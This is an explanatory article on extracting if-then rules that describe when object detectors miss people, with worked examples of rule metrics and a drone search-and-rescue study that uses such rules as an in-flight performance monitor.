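# Explaining object detector failures with rule extraction: rules that describe when a detector misses people

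## From a detector's hits and misses to a set of rules

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "car" and a score. Search-and-rescue robots and fruit-harvesting robots use detectors, and self-driving cars use them to avoid pedestrians. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters when it will fail. Failures are common. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) ran two well-known detectors on COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs. One missed 28.8% of the objects and the other missed 32.7%.

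Rule extraction is an attempt to describe such failures in words that people already use. Engineers run the detector on images in which every person has been marked, note whom it found and whom it missed, and describe each case by attributes, which are readable properties such as brightness or distance. A learning algorithm then searches the resulting table for short if-then rules, such as "if the person is small and the image is dark, the detector misses the person". Engineers can dispute such a rule or look for counterexamples. They can also compare it with the operational design domain, the set of conditions (time of day, weather, illumination) under which a system is supposed to work. In *Transparent Assessment of Automated Human Detection in Aerial Images via Explainable AI*, Narteni, Mongelli and colleagues (2025) also want to run the rules alongside a drone's detector, as an alarm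 for images on which it is likely to fail. They illustrate the need for this with an aerial photograph in which the detector finds the people and a darker, noisier copy in which it misses one of them.

Before the algorithm searches for rules, a person has to decide what counts as a miss and what each row of the table represents. Those decisions change the rules it finds.

### What counts as a miss

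Most detectors produce far more boxes than there are objects and then discard nearly all of them. Miller and colleagues describe how two common designs do this. One network turns the pixels into feature maps. The detector lays a dense grid of candidate boxes over those maps; RetinaNet, one of the two detectors in the study, starts with 163,206 candidates for a 640 by 480 pixel image. A small network then shifts and stretches each candidate to fit its contents, and another gives it a score for every class and for "background". The detector discards candidates whose scores stay below a cut-off. When several remaining candidates have the same class and overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others.

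To decide whether a remaining box is a hit, evaluators compare it with the boxes that human annotators drew, known as the ground truth. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they occupy together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes an IoU of 0. The usual threshold for a hit is 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds. If a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, so the person counts as found. If the box is another 5 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 2,500/5,500, or 0.45, and the person counts as missed, although someone looking at the screen would say the detector had found them. The same happens with a partly hidden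 person if the annotators boxed the whole body and the detector boxes only the visible top 45% of it.

Evaluators also need a procedure for pairing boxes with people. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. They go through the predicted boxes from the highest score to the lowest and match each box to the person it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. Each person can be matched only once, so a second box on the same person counts as a false detection. Anyone left without a box is a missed person (a false negative), and the miss rate is the number of missed people divided by the total number of people.

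A miss can have different causes. Miller and colleagues examined which component had failed in each of two detectors. Scoring errors caused 77.5% of the misses in one detector and 94% in the other, mostly because the detector scored the contents of a well-placed box as background. The network that adjusts the boxes caused at most 2.5%. Even misses that looked like poor box placement usually came from the scores, for instance when a badly placed box had a higher score than a good one and replaced it. On photographs of objects at unusual angles, the main cause was instead that the detectors confused one class with another. Both detectors are old, and newer designs may fail in different proportions. A table with a single "missed" column groups all these causes together, so a rule learned from it cannot distinguish them.

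### Building the table

With one row per person, the table might begin like this (the values are invented; brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white):

| Person | Height in image | Brightness | Share of body hidden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 pixels | 0.61 | 0% | found |
| 2 | 38 pixels | 0.22 | 10% | missed |
| 3 | 41 pixels | 0.58 | 0% | found |
| 4 | 95 pixels | 0.19 | 70% | missed |

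Engineers run the detector on labelled images and mark each case as a success or a failure. They then attach the attributes to each case, fit rules to the resulting table, and check the rules on held-out cases, which were not used to fit them.

Narteni and colleagues compute the attributes from the image, while Khoshkdahan and colleagues derive a pedestrian's posture from body joints that annotators marked. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) uses street scenes from a video game, generated by a program that sets the hour, the weather and the car's colour, so these attributes are known exactly. Rules can include only recorded attributes. If nobody recorded rain, the algorithm will instead use a recorded attribute that tends to go with it, such as darkness.

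The choice of unit matters more than one might expect. Kim and colleagues label whole images. For each image they compute the F1 score, a combined measure of hits, misses and false boxes:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false boxes)

An image counts as correct if its F1 score is above 0.8. If the detector misses one car and draws no false boxes, an image with three cars has an F1 score of exactly 0.8 and counts as a failure, while an image with four cars scores 0.86 and counts as a success. A rule learner trained on such labels could well produce rules that link failure to sparse scenes, even though the detector missed one car in each image. An image can also count as a failure when the detector missed nothing. For example, an image with one car, correctly found, and one false box has an F1 score of 0.67. These labels may be acceptable in a study of a detector's overall quality, but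 they are less suited to explaining which people a detector misses, because they also depend on false boxes and on the number of objects in the image.

Using one row per person avoids this, but it leaves false boxes out of the table, because they contain no person whose attributes could be recorded. The rows are also no longer independent. Ten people in one dark photograph produce ten rows with the same brightness, and a pedestrian who stays in view of a video camera for three seconds produces about 90 nearly identical rows. The evaluation plan in *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a solar-assisted robot, therefore adds a count by encounter, in which one meeting with an object is one event however many frames it lasts.

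Whether a person counts as missed also depends on the score cut-off below which boxes are ignored. Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted misses at four cut-off settings, using the same detectors and pedestrians each time. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, missed 5.9% of pedestrians with no cut-off, 19.8% at 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. With no cut-off, a miss means that the detector produced no usable box. At 0.75, it mostly means that the detector produced a box with a middling score, which may have different causes. Results for the larger YOLOv12-X hint at this. With no cut-off, it missed people seen from the side no more often than people seen from the front, but at 0.75 it missed them more often, by 3.4 percentage points. A rule linking side views to misses would therefore appear at 0.75 but not without a cut-off.

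Removing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because lowering it also lets in more false detections, as *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) explains. The sensible choice is the cut-off at which the system will run. The overlap threshold should also suit the system's use. *Leveraging YOLO-World and GPT-4V LMMs for Zero-Shot Person Detection and Action Recognition in Drone Imagery* (2024) accepts an overlap of 10%, because for some drone missions finding a person matters more than placing the box well. With that threshold, the shifted box from the earlier example would easily count as a hit.

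### Rules about errors, and other kinds of explanation

The outcome column sets this approach apart from most research on explaining neural networks. Researchers in that field often use a surrogate model, a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a complex one. For example, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans induce if-then-else rules that reproduce a network's predictions in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*. Researchers judge such a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which its output matches the network's.

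Fidelity to a detector's outputs doesn't help much with explaining misses, because even a perfect imitation would return no box both for an empty pavement and for one with a missed person on it. Detection scores don't help either, since a check of their reliability covers only the boxes that the detector returned, as *Zephyron* points out. Learning about misses requires comparing the outputs with the ground truth, which the best-known explanation methods never do, as Buchwinkler observes in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*. Buchwinkler builds on *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, in which Cito, Dillig and Kim (2021) label each prediction as right or wrong and then learn rules for the wrong ones. The same approach can be applied to a detector by labelling each person as detected or missed and then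 learning rules for the missed ones.

Sometimes the two approaches are combined. Kim and colleagues wanted to use Anchors, a method that searches for high-precision rules by querying a model repeatedly. Rendering a new scene for each query would have taken too long, so they trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict from a scene's attributes whether the detector would be correct, and queried the forest instead. The resulting rules describe the detector only as far as the forest matches it, so fidelity matters again, but it is easy to misread here. If a detector finds nine people in ten, a surrogate that always predicts "found" has a fidelity of 90% but is useless for explaining misses because it never predicts one.

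Heat maps are the other familiar form of explanation. In *Black-Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues make them by covering random parts of an image and running the detector on each masked copy. They weight each mask by how similar the best-matching box is to the detection they want to explain. The weighted sum of the masks is a map of the regions the detection depends on. The method can also be applied to a miss, with the annotators' box as the target.

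A map of this kind explains only one box in one image, and, as Kim and colleagues object, someone still has to look at it and decide what the bright patch means. Petsiuk and colleagues do average their maps over all detections of a class, and in one case the average showed that a detector relied on a marker in the top-left corner of the image. This worked because the marker was always in the same position. Darkness and distance have no fixed position in an image, but a rule over a whole data set can include them as conditions, though it does not explain any single miss. *How do I fool you?* (2019) draws the general distinction between explanations of individual predictions, which suit someone who reviews every decision, and global explanations, which summarise the whole model.

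### Splitting and covering

Suppose a detector has processed images of 1,000 people and missed 100 of them. The attributes are size and brightness, each with two values.

| | Dark image | Bright image |
|---|---|---|
| Small person | 80 people, 48 missed | 120 people, 22 missed |
| Large person | 220 people, 12 missed | 580 people, 18 missed |

A decision tree splits the table into ever smaller groups. At each step the algorithm tries every attribute and keeps the split that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini index, which for two outcomes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of misses in a group. It is 0 for a group with a single outcome and 0.5 for an even mixture. For all 1,000 people, p is 0.1 and the index is 0.18. Splitting by brightness lowers the average index of the two groups, weighted by the number of people in each, to 0.171. Splitting by size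 lowers it to 0.149, so the tree splits by size first. The algorithm then repeats this inside each group, and it splits the small people by brightness. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is a rule, and the path to the group with the highest share of misses is "if small and dark, then missed".

The tree normally labels each end point with the majority outcome there. The detector missed 22 of the 120 small people in bright images, or 18%, nearly twice the average rate, but that end point is still labeled "found" because the detector found most of them. When misses are rare, labeling by majority can leave most of them without a rule, as it does here for 52 of the 100 misses.

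Covering algorithms learn rules one at a time. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) describes the basic form. The algorithm starts with a rule that has no conditions and so applies to everybody. It tries each possible condition, adds the best one, and repeats this until the rule is good enough or applies to nobody the detector found. In the example, "small" raises the share of misses from 10% to 35%, while "dark" raises it only to 20%, so the algorithm picks "small" first. Adding "dark" then raises the share to 60%. The algorithm stores this rule, removes the 80 people it applies to, and starts again with the remaining 920, of whom the detector missed 52.

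Both methods find the same first rule here, but their later rules differ. The covering algorithm's next rule is "small", with 22 misses among the 120 people it matches once those covered by the first rule are removed. In the full table, "small" matches 200 people and 70 misses. Some programs output an ordered list, in which each rule applies only where all earlier rules did not, and others output a set of rules that each stand alone. A reader who interprets a rule from an ordered list on its own will get the wrong numbers.

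According to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models explOiting Sophisticated Algorithms* (2025), the end points of a tree cannot overlap, which can make its rules longer than necessary. If a detector misses people who are small and in the dark, and also people who are half hidden and side-on, two overlapping rules are enough to describe its misses. A tree that splits first by size needs three: "small and dark", "small, bright, half hidden and side-on", and "large, half hidden and side-on". Splitting first by another attribute would still repeat some conditions. Narteni (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, adds that each split in a tree is based on fewer cases than the one above it, so a single dominant attribute at the top can distort everything below. For the drone study, Narteni and colleagues used the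 Logic Learning Machine, whose rules may overlap.

Researchers often try both tree learners and covering algorithms. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026), which is about systems that combine software with physical machinery, offers a tree learner and the covering algorithm RIPPER as alternatives for explaining failed tests. The PART algorithm combines the two approaches by repeatedly growing a partial tree and taking one rule from it.

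Neither method works well when misses depend on two attributes jointly. If smaller people need more contrast for the detector to find them, the line between hits and misses runs diagonally across a plot of size against contrast. Conditions such as "height below 60 pixels" can only split the plot parallel to an axis, so they approximate the diagonal with a staircase of many small rules. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that such a large set of rules is as uninformative to a person as the weights of a neural network, even when its predictions are good. An engineer can add an attribute that combines size and contrast, but only if they already suspect that the two matter jointly.

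Some rules fit the data only by chance, and a search for the best fit tends to pick them. Even Fürnkranz's toy example, with four attributes that have nine values between them, allows 109 possible rules, and a real table allows vastly more. Fürnkranz describes an absurd learner that writes one rule for every positive case, listing all its attribute values. Its rules fit the training data perfectly but are worthless on anything new. Testing rules on held-out data exposes this problem. In the toy example, the learned list of rules classifies 17 of the 18 training cases correctly and 5 of the 6 held-out cases, a small drop that is typical. For detectors, the way the data is divided also matters, because held-out data is hardly new if it contains frames of the same pedestrians as the training data.

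### How good is a rule?

The rule "small and dark" applies to 80 of the 1,000 people. The detector missed 48 of these and found 32. These counts and the totals, 100 missed and 900 found, are enough to compute everything used in the later cases.

| Measure | Formula | "Small and dark" |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | missed people / all people | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Coverage | people under the rule / all people | 80/1,000 = 8% |
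| Precision | missed people under the rule / people under the rule | 48/80 = 60% |
| Recall | missed people under the rule / missed people | 48/100 = 48% |
| False-alarm rate | found people under the rule / found people | 32/900 = 3.6% |
| Lift | precision / base rate | 60%/10% = 6 |

Someone who receives an alarm can use precision to judge how likely it is to be right. Recall is the share of all misses that the rule covers, here 48 of the 100. Lift is the miss rate under the rule divided by the overall miss rate.

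A high lift is easier to reach when misses are rare, because precision cannot exceed 100%. For one scenario, Kim and colleagues report a rule under which the share of failures rises from 34.7% to 87.2%. That is a lift of 2.5, and the highest possible lift at a base rate of 34.7% is 2.9. The lift of 6 in the invented example would be impossible at that base rate.

The names of these measures are inconsistent. Narteni uses "covering" for what the table calls recall, and "error" for the false-alarm rate. Fürnkranz lists "confidence" and "rule accuracy" as other names for precision, and uses "coverage" in one place for the share of all examples under a rule and in another for the number of positive examples under it. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) uses "support" for coverage and "accuracy" for precision. Much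 of the literature on detectors also uses "confidence" for the detection score, and detectors have their own precision and recall, which concern boxes and people rather than rules.

These differences are large enough to mislead. The rule "small and dark" has an error of 3.6% by Narteni's definition, but 40% if "error" means the share of alarms that are wrong. Fürnkranz defines the error of a set of rules as the share of all cases that it classifies wrongly. If this rule were the whole set, it would overlook 52 misses and raise 32 false alarms in 1,000 people, an error of 8.4%. Predicting "found" for everybody has an error of 10% by that definition, so the rule is only a small improvement by this measure.

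Narteni also defines the relevance of a rule as its recall multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. For "small and dark", relevance is 0.48 × 0.964, or 0.46. When misses are rare, any reasonably narrow rule has a low false-alarm rate, so its relevance is close to its recall.

A percentage also doesn't show how many cases it is based on. Fürnkranz compares a rule that covers one case, correctly, with a rule that covers 99 cases, all correctly. Both have a precision of 100%, but one additional counterexample would reduce the first to 50% and the second to 99%. Confidence intervals are a better remedy, but the Laplace estimate is a simple one. It adds one imaginary case of each outcome before dividing, which gives the single-case rule a score of 2/3 and lowers the "small and dark" rule only from 60% to 59.8%.

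Precision has another weakness, which is its dependence on the base rate:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If the rule's recall stays at 48% and its false-alarm rate at 3.6%, but the detector misses 2% of people instead of 10%, the rule's precision and lift move in opposite directions. Among 10,000 people, the detector now misses 200, and the rule picks out 96 of them. It also picks out about 348 of the 9,800 people the detector found. So 96 of the 444 people it picks out were missed, and precision falls from 60% to about 22%, while lift rises from 6 to nearly 11. The rule can therefore look worse or better than before, depending on whether a paper reports precision or lift.

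A change in the base rate can also make a rule look more precise. Engineers with few misses in their data may keep all of them and only a sample of the people the detector found, to give the learning algorithm a balanced table. If half the rows are misses, the precision of "small and dark" comes out at 93%, although the detector and the rule are the same. As long as the sampling is random, recall and the false-alarm rate don't change, and the formula converts the precision back to the original mixture. The formula can't correct for a real change of conditions, such as a move from night to day or from a score cut-off of 0.75 to one of 0.25. Such a change alters the base rate and very likely recall and the false-alarm rate too, so the precision has to be measured again.

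## Rules for when a drone's detector misses people

Search and rescue teams use drones that depend on a detector to find people from above. Aviation authorities cannot yet certify such a detector in the ordinary way, because their procedures are designed for software whose behaviour engineers have specified, and nobody specifies what a neural network learns from its data. Narteni and colleagues at Italy's National Research Council and the German Aerospace Center tried to address this problem with if-then rules that a drone could check during flight.

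Narteni and colleagues used 1,924 images from PeopleOnGrass, a public collection of aerial photographs of people on mostly grassy ground. According to Dataset Ninja, the full collection has 2,900 images taken from heights of 4 to 103 metres and at angles from horizontal to straight down. The team kept images from between 4 and 70 metres. To save computation, they cropped each photograph to a central square of 2,160 pixels a side and shrank it to 1,080. The originals are 3,840 pixels wide, so the crop discards 44% of each picture. After shrinking, a person who was 40 pixels tall in the photograph is 20 pixels tall when the detector receives it. Rules learned from these images describe how the detector performs with this preparation. With full-size images, the detector would probably miss fewer people at 60 metres, and the rules might well be different.

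The rule learner's table has one row per image, with columns for the image's properties and an outcome of good or bad detector performance. A row doesn't show which person the detector missed, but a drone in flight cannot measure the height or posture of a person its detector has not found. It can compute the brightness of any image. A rule such as "small and dark" is fine for analysing a test set, but for an alarm, engineers need a substitute for the person's size, such as altitude.

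Choosing the properties was a large part of the work, because few simple measurements of an image separate a detector's successes from its failures. Narteni, whose 2025 thesis briefly describes the project, selected them with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. One use for the coefficient is to remove properties that nearly duplicate others. If mean and median brightness correlate at 0.98, a learner will use whichever fits slightly better, and a new sample of images could switch that choice and change the rules.

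The coefficient can also measure how strongly a property is associated with failure, but this use is riskier. Suppose a detector fails on very dark images and on images with strong glare, but works well in between. Brightness and failure may then have a correlation near zero, so selecting properties by correlation would exclude brightness. A rule learner could easily have described these failures with two rules, one for each end of the brightness scale.

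### How the Logic Learning Machine builds its rules

The drone study uses the Logic Learning Machine, a rule learner from the company Rulex. It converts the whole table to zeros and ones, searches for patterns among them, and converts the patterns back to readable conditions. Most other rule learners work directly with thresholds on attributes.

It begins by cutting each numerical attribute into a few intervals. It then gives each interval one bit, which is 0 if the value lies in that interval and 1 if it does not. (The technical name is inverse only-one coding.) With three levels of brightness, "dark" becomes 011, "medium" becomes 101 and "bright" becomes 110. The program joins the strings for all attributes into one long string per image. Here are four invented images, with noise as the other attribute:

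| Image | Brightness | Noise | Bits 1–3 | Bits 4–6 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | high | 011 | 110 | bad |
| B | dark | medium | 011 | 101 | bad |
| C | bright | high | 110 | 110 | good |
| D | medium | low | 101 | 011 | good |

A procedure called shadow clustering then treats the table as a truth table (a list of inputs and outputs) with most of its rows missing, and reconstructs a logical function that fits the known rows. It builds this function from implicants. In the simplest case, an implicant for "bad" is a set of bits that are all 1 in some bad images and never all 1 in a good one.

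In the example, bits 2, 3 and 4 are 1 in both bad images. No single one of these bits separates the bad images from C and D, because each is also 1 in C or D. Bits 2 and 3 together do separate them, and so do bits 3 and 4.

In the last step, the program translates the implicants into rules. If bits 2 and 3 are both 1, the brightness is neither medium nor bright, which gives "if the image is dark, then performance is bad". If bits 3 and 4 are both 1, the image is not bright and the noise is not low, which gives "if brightness is at most medium and noise is at least medium, then performance is bad". Both rules fit all four images, but only the second predicts bad performance on a fifth image with medium brightness and medium noise, and the table doesn't show which rule is right.

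A covering algorithm would have stored one of these rules, removed A and B, and stopped. The Logic Learning Machine builds its implicants from the whole training set, so it can keep both rules. With real data, ordinary rules may also cover some cases with the other outcome. Narteni treats training with zero error as a special setting.

### Overlapping rules and their votes

An image may satisfy rules that predict opposite outcomes. The Logic Learning Machine resolves this with a vote weighted by each rule's relevance, which is its recall multiplied by one minus its false-alarm rate. For each outcome, the program adds up the relevance of the rules that the image satisfies and divides by the total relevance of all rules for that outcome. Suppose the rules for "bad" have relevances of 0.46, 0.20 and 0.14, which total 0.80, and the rules for "good" total 1.50. If an image satisfies only the "bad"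 rule with relevance 0.46 and a "good" rule with relevance 0.60, the vote for "bad" is 0.46/0.80, or 0.575, and the vote for "good" is 0.60/1.50, or 0.40. "Bad" wins with 59% of the combined vote, although the "good" rule has the higher relevance.

Narteni calls this share a probability, which could mislead readers. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common failures are, so the share doesn't either. If the detector fails on one image in ten, far fewer than 59% of such images may be failures.

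Relevance also favours broad rules when failures are rare. The 1,000 people from the earlier example, of whom the detector missed 100, show how far this can go:

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and dark | 48% | 3.6% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Small | 70% | 14.4% | 35% | 0.60 |
| Dark | 60% | 26.7% | 20% | 0.44 |

The rule "small" ranks highest of the three by relevance, but nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false. Someone who reads only the top of a list sorted by relevance could therefore choose a poor rule for an alarm.

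A related measure shows how much each condition contributes to a rule. For each condition, Narteni takes the rise in the false-alarm rate when the condition is removed and multiplies it by the recall of the full rule. Removing "dark" from "small and dark" raises the false-alarm rate from 3.6% to 14.4%, while removing "small" raises it to 26.7%. The size condition therefore counts about twice as much as the darkness condition (0.11 against 0.05). The Logic Learning Machine combines these values over all rules to rank the attributes, which helps when there are too many rules to read one by one.

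### Trees, skope-rules and fuzzy statements

Narteni also tried decision trees and skope-rules on the drone data. A tree assigns each image to exactly one end point, so its rules never conflict and no vote is needed. It also labels every image, which can be a drawback for an alarm. A photograph of a snowfield, unlike anything in the training data, may still be labeled "good". With separate rules, the photograph might satisfy none of them, which would itself be a warning.

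Skope-rules finds precise rules about one outcome at a time. It trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and turns every path, and every part of a path, into a candidate rule. It then discards candidates below a minimum precision or recall and removes near-duplicates. With a minimum precision of 50% and a minimum recall of 10%, it would keep "small and dark" and discard "small". This suits it to failure alarms, where the precision of each rule matters more than sorting every image into good or bad.

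Related work by Samandari, Carlevaro and Mongelli (2025), *eXplainable Checker of Video Analytics Performance in Indoor Smart Mobility*, goes back to trees to check a detector of pedestrians and wheelchairs indoors. Their rules sort the detector's predictions into certain and uncertain, using attributes that they ranked across real and artificially disturbed images. They report a low false-alarm rate, but that alone doesn't show that the rules catch the detector's errors, since rules that never raised an alarm would have a false-alarm rate of zero.

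Whichever learner produced a rule, Narteni tests it with a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in the data with the counts to expect if the rule and the outcome were unrelated. "Small and dark" applies to 80 people. At the overall miss rate of 10%, the detector should have missed 8 of them, but it missed 48. The test takes the squared difference between the actual and the expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds this up for all four combinations of rule and outcome:

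40²/8 + 40²/72 + 40²/92 + 40²/828 ≈ 241.5

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

However, the test can give a significant result for a difference too small to justify an alarm for the pilot. With 20,000 people, half of them under a rule, a miss rate of 11% under the rule and 9% elsewhere gives a value of 22, which is also clearly significant. The test also assumes that the cases are independent and that the rule was fixed in advance, so it needs held-out images.

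*Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* (Alvey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone detector's behaviour in statements such as "many detections at far distances with a low camera angle have a high score". The statements use fuzzy categories instead of hard thresholds, so an altitude can be partly "medium" and partly "high", and a difference of one metre never moves an image abruptly from one to the other. The images are simulated, which gives exact values for the altitude, the camera angle and the position of the sun. A program ranks the statements by qualities such as truth and simplicity, and a language model condenses the best ones into a short summary.

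All ten top-ranked statements about low scores concern objects at close range, while four of the ten about high scores mention far distances and none mentions close ones. This is surprising, since one would expect nearby objects to be easier to detect. But the statements about low scores are very specific, with four or five conditions each, and each covers only a small part of the data. They also describe detection scores, not misses, so they leave out any object the detector didn't draw a box around. They help show when the detector has low confidence in a detection, but the rules of the drone study bear more directly on what it misses.

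### The rules as an alarm in flight

Narteni and colleagues propose to run the rules for good performance as a monitor that raises an alert when an image satisfies none of them. A monitor could instead raise an alert when an image satisfies a rule for bad performance. The two designs treat familiar images much the same, but only the first raises an alert when an image satisfies no rule of either kind. This is safer for a search flight, where an unnecessary alert is a better error than a missing one. The first design can still miss unfamiliar images. If one of the rules for good performance is simply "brightness above 0.4", an image of a snowfield satisfies it and raises no alert, although the training data contain mostly grass.

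The idea fits how aviation regulators have begun to think about machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the concept of an operational design domain from the car industry, and some of its newer objectives include monitoring the inputs to a learned component. The simplest monitor checks whether each image is within the permitted range for every condition, such as altitudes from 4 to 70 metres and brightness from 0.2 to 0.9. Another compares the image with the distribution of the training images. Neither takes account of how well the detector performs. The detector may still miss people in an image that is within every range, perhaps because dim light and high altitude together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Rules learned from failures can describe such combinations.

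Engineers can respond to a rule like this by shrinking the operational design domain, for example by limiting the altitude at dusk, or by collecting more training images of the combination of conditions where the detector fails and later widening the domain again. Narteni describes a car-industry standard on the safety of intended functions that organises this work. The standard distinguishes known dangerous situations from unknown ones, and aims to turn unknown dangers into known ones and then reduce them. Failure rules help engineers discover unknown dangers, but only for conditions that occur in the test data.

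In January 2025, the drone study still listed the main process standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, as upcoming. Work on monitors has gone ahead anyway. In a project that ran through the 2025 fiscal year, NASA developed a framework for checking the computer vision of emergency-response drones during flight.

EASA also distinguishes degrees of danger outside the training conditions. *Rule-based out-of-distribution detection* (De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues, 2023) presents these as four coloured zones. In the green zone, the data match the training data. In the yellow zone, they do not, but the system still works. In the orange zone, the system makes mistakes, but the surroundings make them harmless. In the red zone, the mistakes are dangerous. A failure rule may help to separate yellow from orange, but it cannot separate orange from red, because that depends on what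 the drone is doing. For example, missing a walker could be fatal during a landing but is only a nuisance during a survey of farmland.

De Bernardi and colleagues also used rules to detect unfamiliar data, such as the snowfield. They count how often each rule applies in each of many batches of training data, which shows how much the counts normally vary. If the counts for a new batch fall outside that range, the conditions have probably changed. The method was tested on vehicle convoys, network traffic and machine wear. According to Narteni's summary, simple distances between the counts detected every changed batch, while another measure, mutual information, missed 8% of them in the convoy test.

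The method evaluates batches of frames, so it would detect that a drone has moved from meadows to snow but not that a particular frame is bad. It also works less well with short, general rules, which are the easiest for people to read, because frames satisfy them equally often in nearly every batch.

### What withholding images does to recall

Narteni and colleagues tested the monitor by using the rules to filter out images associated with bad performance. They report that precision and recall were higher with the filter than for the detector alone. However, the filter left the detector unchanged and removed some of its hardest images from the test.

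A monitor can raise recall even when the system finds fewer people. Of the 1,000 people in the example, the detector alone finds 900, a recall of 90%. If the monitor withholds the images of the 80 people who match the rule "small and dark", the detector finds 868 of the remaining 920, and recall rises to 94.3%. But the 80 people are still on the ground, and unless something else deals with the withheld images, the system finds only 868 of the 1,000, or 86.8%.

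A cruder monitor that withholds every dark image looks just as good by the usual measure and is much worse in practice:

| | No monitor | Withhold "small and dark" | Withhold "dark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People withheld | 0 | 80 | 300 |
| Found among the rest | 900 of 1,000 | 868 of 920 | 660 of 700 |
| Recall on the rest | 90% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Share of all people found | 90% | 86.8% | 66% |

Recall on the remaining people rises whenever the miss rate among the withheld people is above average. A gain in recall therefore shows that the rules pick out difficult images, but it doesn't show how many people the complete system would find. To show that, a study also has to report how much the monitor withheld and what happened to it.

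The main design question is what to do with the withheld images. If a human operator reviews them, the monitor helps only if the operator finds more than 32 of the 80 people, because the detector would have found 32 by itself. That may not be hard. With the cruder monitor, the operator has to find more than 240 of 300. Alternatively, the system could keep the detector's boxes and only warn that an image without boxes may still contain people. This loses no one the detector found, but gives the operator more to look at.

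The workload also depends on images without people, which a collection like PeopleOnGrass is not designed to represent. Most frames from a long search show only ground, and a dark frame sets off the alarm whether or not anyone is in it. An alarm that seems tolerable on test photographs could therefore sound for half of an evening flight.

There is also a mathematical account of what rules of this kind can achieve. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, study a model that takes a series of GPS positions and predicts whether the person was walking, cycling, driving, or travelling by bus or train. Their error-detecting rules withdraw a prediction and replace it with "unknown" if certain conditions hold. Let P and R be the model's original precision and recall for a class, s the share of its predictions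 that a rule withdraws, and c the share of the withdrawn predictions that were wrong. As long as s is no greater than 1 − P, they prove that

gain in precision ≤ c × s

and, for recall,

loss of recall = (1 − c) × s × R/P

The proofs don't depend on GPS data, so the formulas also apply to a detector's boxes. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes for 1,000 people and 900 of the boxes are correct, so precision and recall are both 90%. A rule withdraws 80 boxes (8%), of which 48 (60%) were false. Precision rises by 4.3 percentage points to 94.3% (868/920), within the formula's limit of 0.6 × 0.08, or 4.8 points. Recall falls by 0.4 × 0.08, or 3.2 points, to 86.8%.

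Xi and colleagues count every case, including the withdrawn ones. Under that count, recall can only fall or stay the same, because withdrawing boxes cannot detect more people. The drone study's higher recall must therefore refer only to the images that passed the filter.

The same formulas can guide the choice of rules. The algorithm of Xi and colleagues repeatedly adds the condition that catches the most errors, rejecting any that would push the loss of recall over a preset limit. A rescue team might set that limit at one percentage point, which would exclude the rule above. On the GPS data, the learned rules detected the leading model's errors with an F1 score of 0.875. Xi and colleagues also have rules that correct errors by assigning a different class. Those could help when a detector has labelled a person as a dog, but not when it has drawn no box around the person.

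### When the rules themselves are wrong

Narteni calls the drone project's results preliminary and describes a problem with every monitor of this kind. The rules come from a learned model, whose own errors carry over into the monitor and are harder to notice there. An operator soon learns about false alarms, because the image shows that nothing was wrong, but nothing prompts the operator to check the image when there is no alarm. With "small and dark" as the only rule, the monitor raises no alarm for 920 people, and the detector missed 52 of them. Narteni also asks what to conclude if real and synthetic images produce different rules.

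One response is to make the rules stricter. In earlier work, Narteni adjusted the rules' thresholds to leave as few dangerous cases as possible in the region marked safe. This worked well in tests on vehicle convoys and physical fatigue, but a region with no failures in one dataset may contain some in another.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels. It adjusts the size of these sets to guarantee that they leave out the true label no more often than a chosen rate. CONFIDERAI, Narteni's version for rules, first scores how badly an image fits a label, based on where the image lies within the rules' boundaries, how the rules overlap, and how relevant they are. An image deep inside a highly relevant rule for "good" has a low score for that label.

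The next step is calibration. Suppose engineers set aside 199 images that were not used to learn the rules, and want an error rate of at most 5%. They compute each image's score for its true label, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the 190th as the cut-off (95% of 199 + 1). For a new image, the method keeps every label that scores at or below the cut-off. The result may be "good", "bad", both or neither. A cautious monitor lets an image pass only if "good" is the sole label kept.

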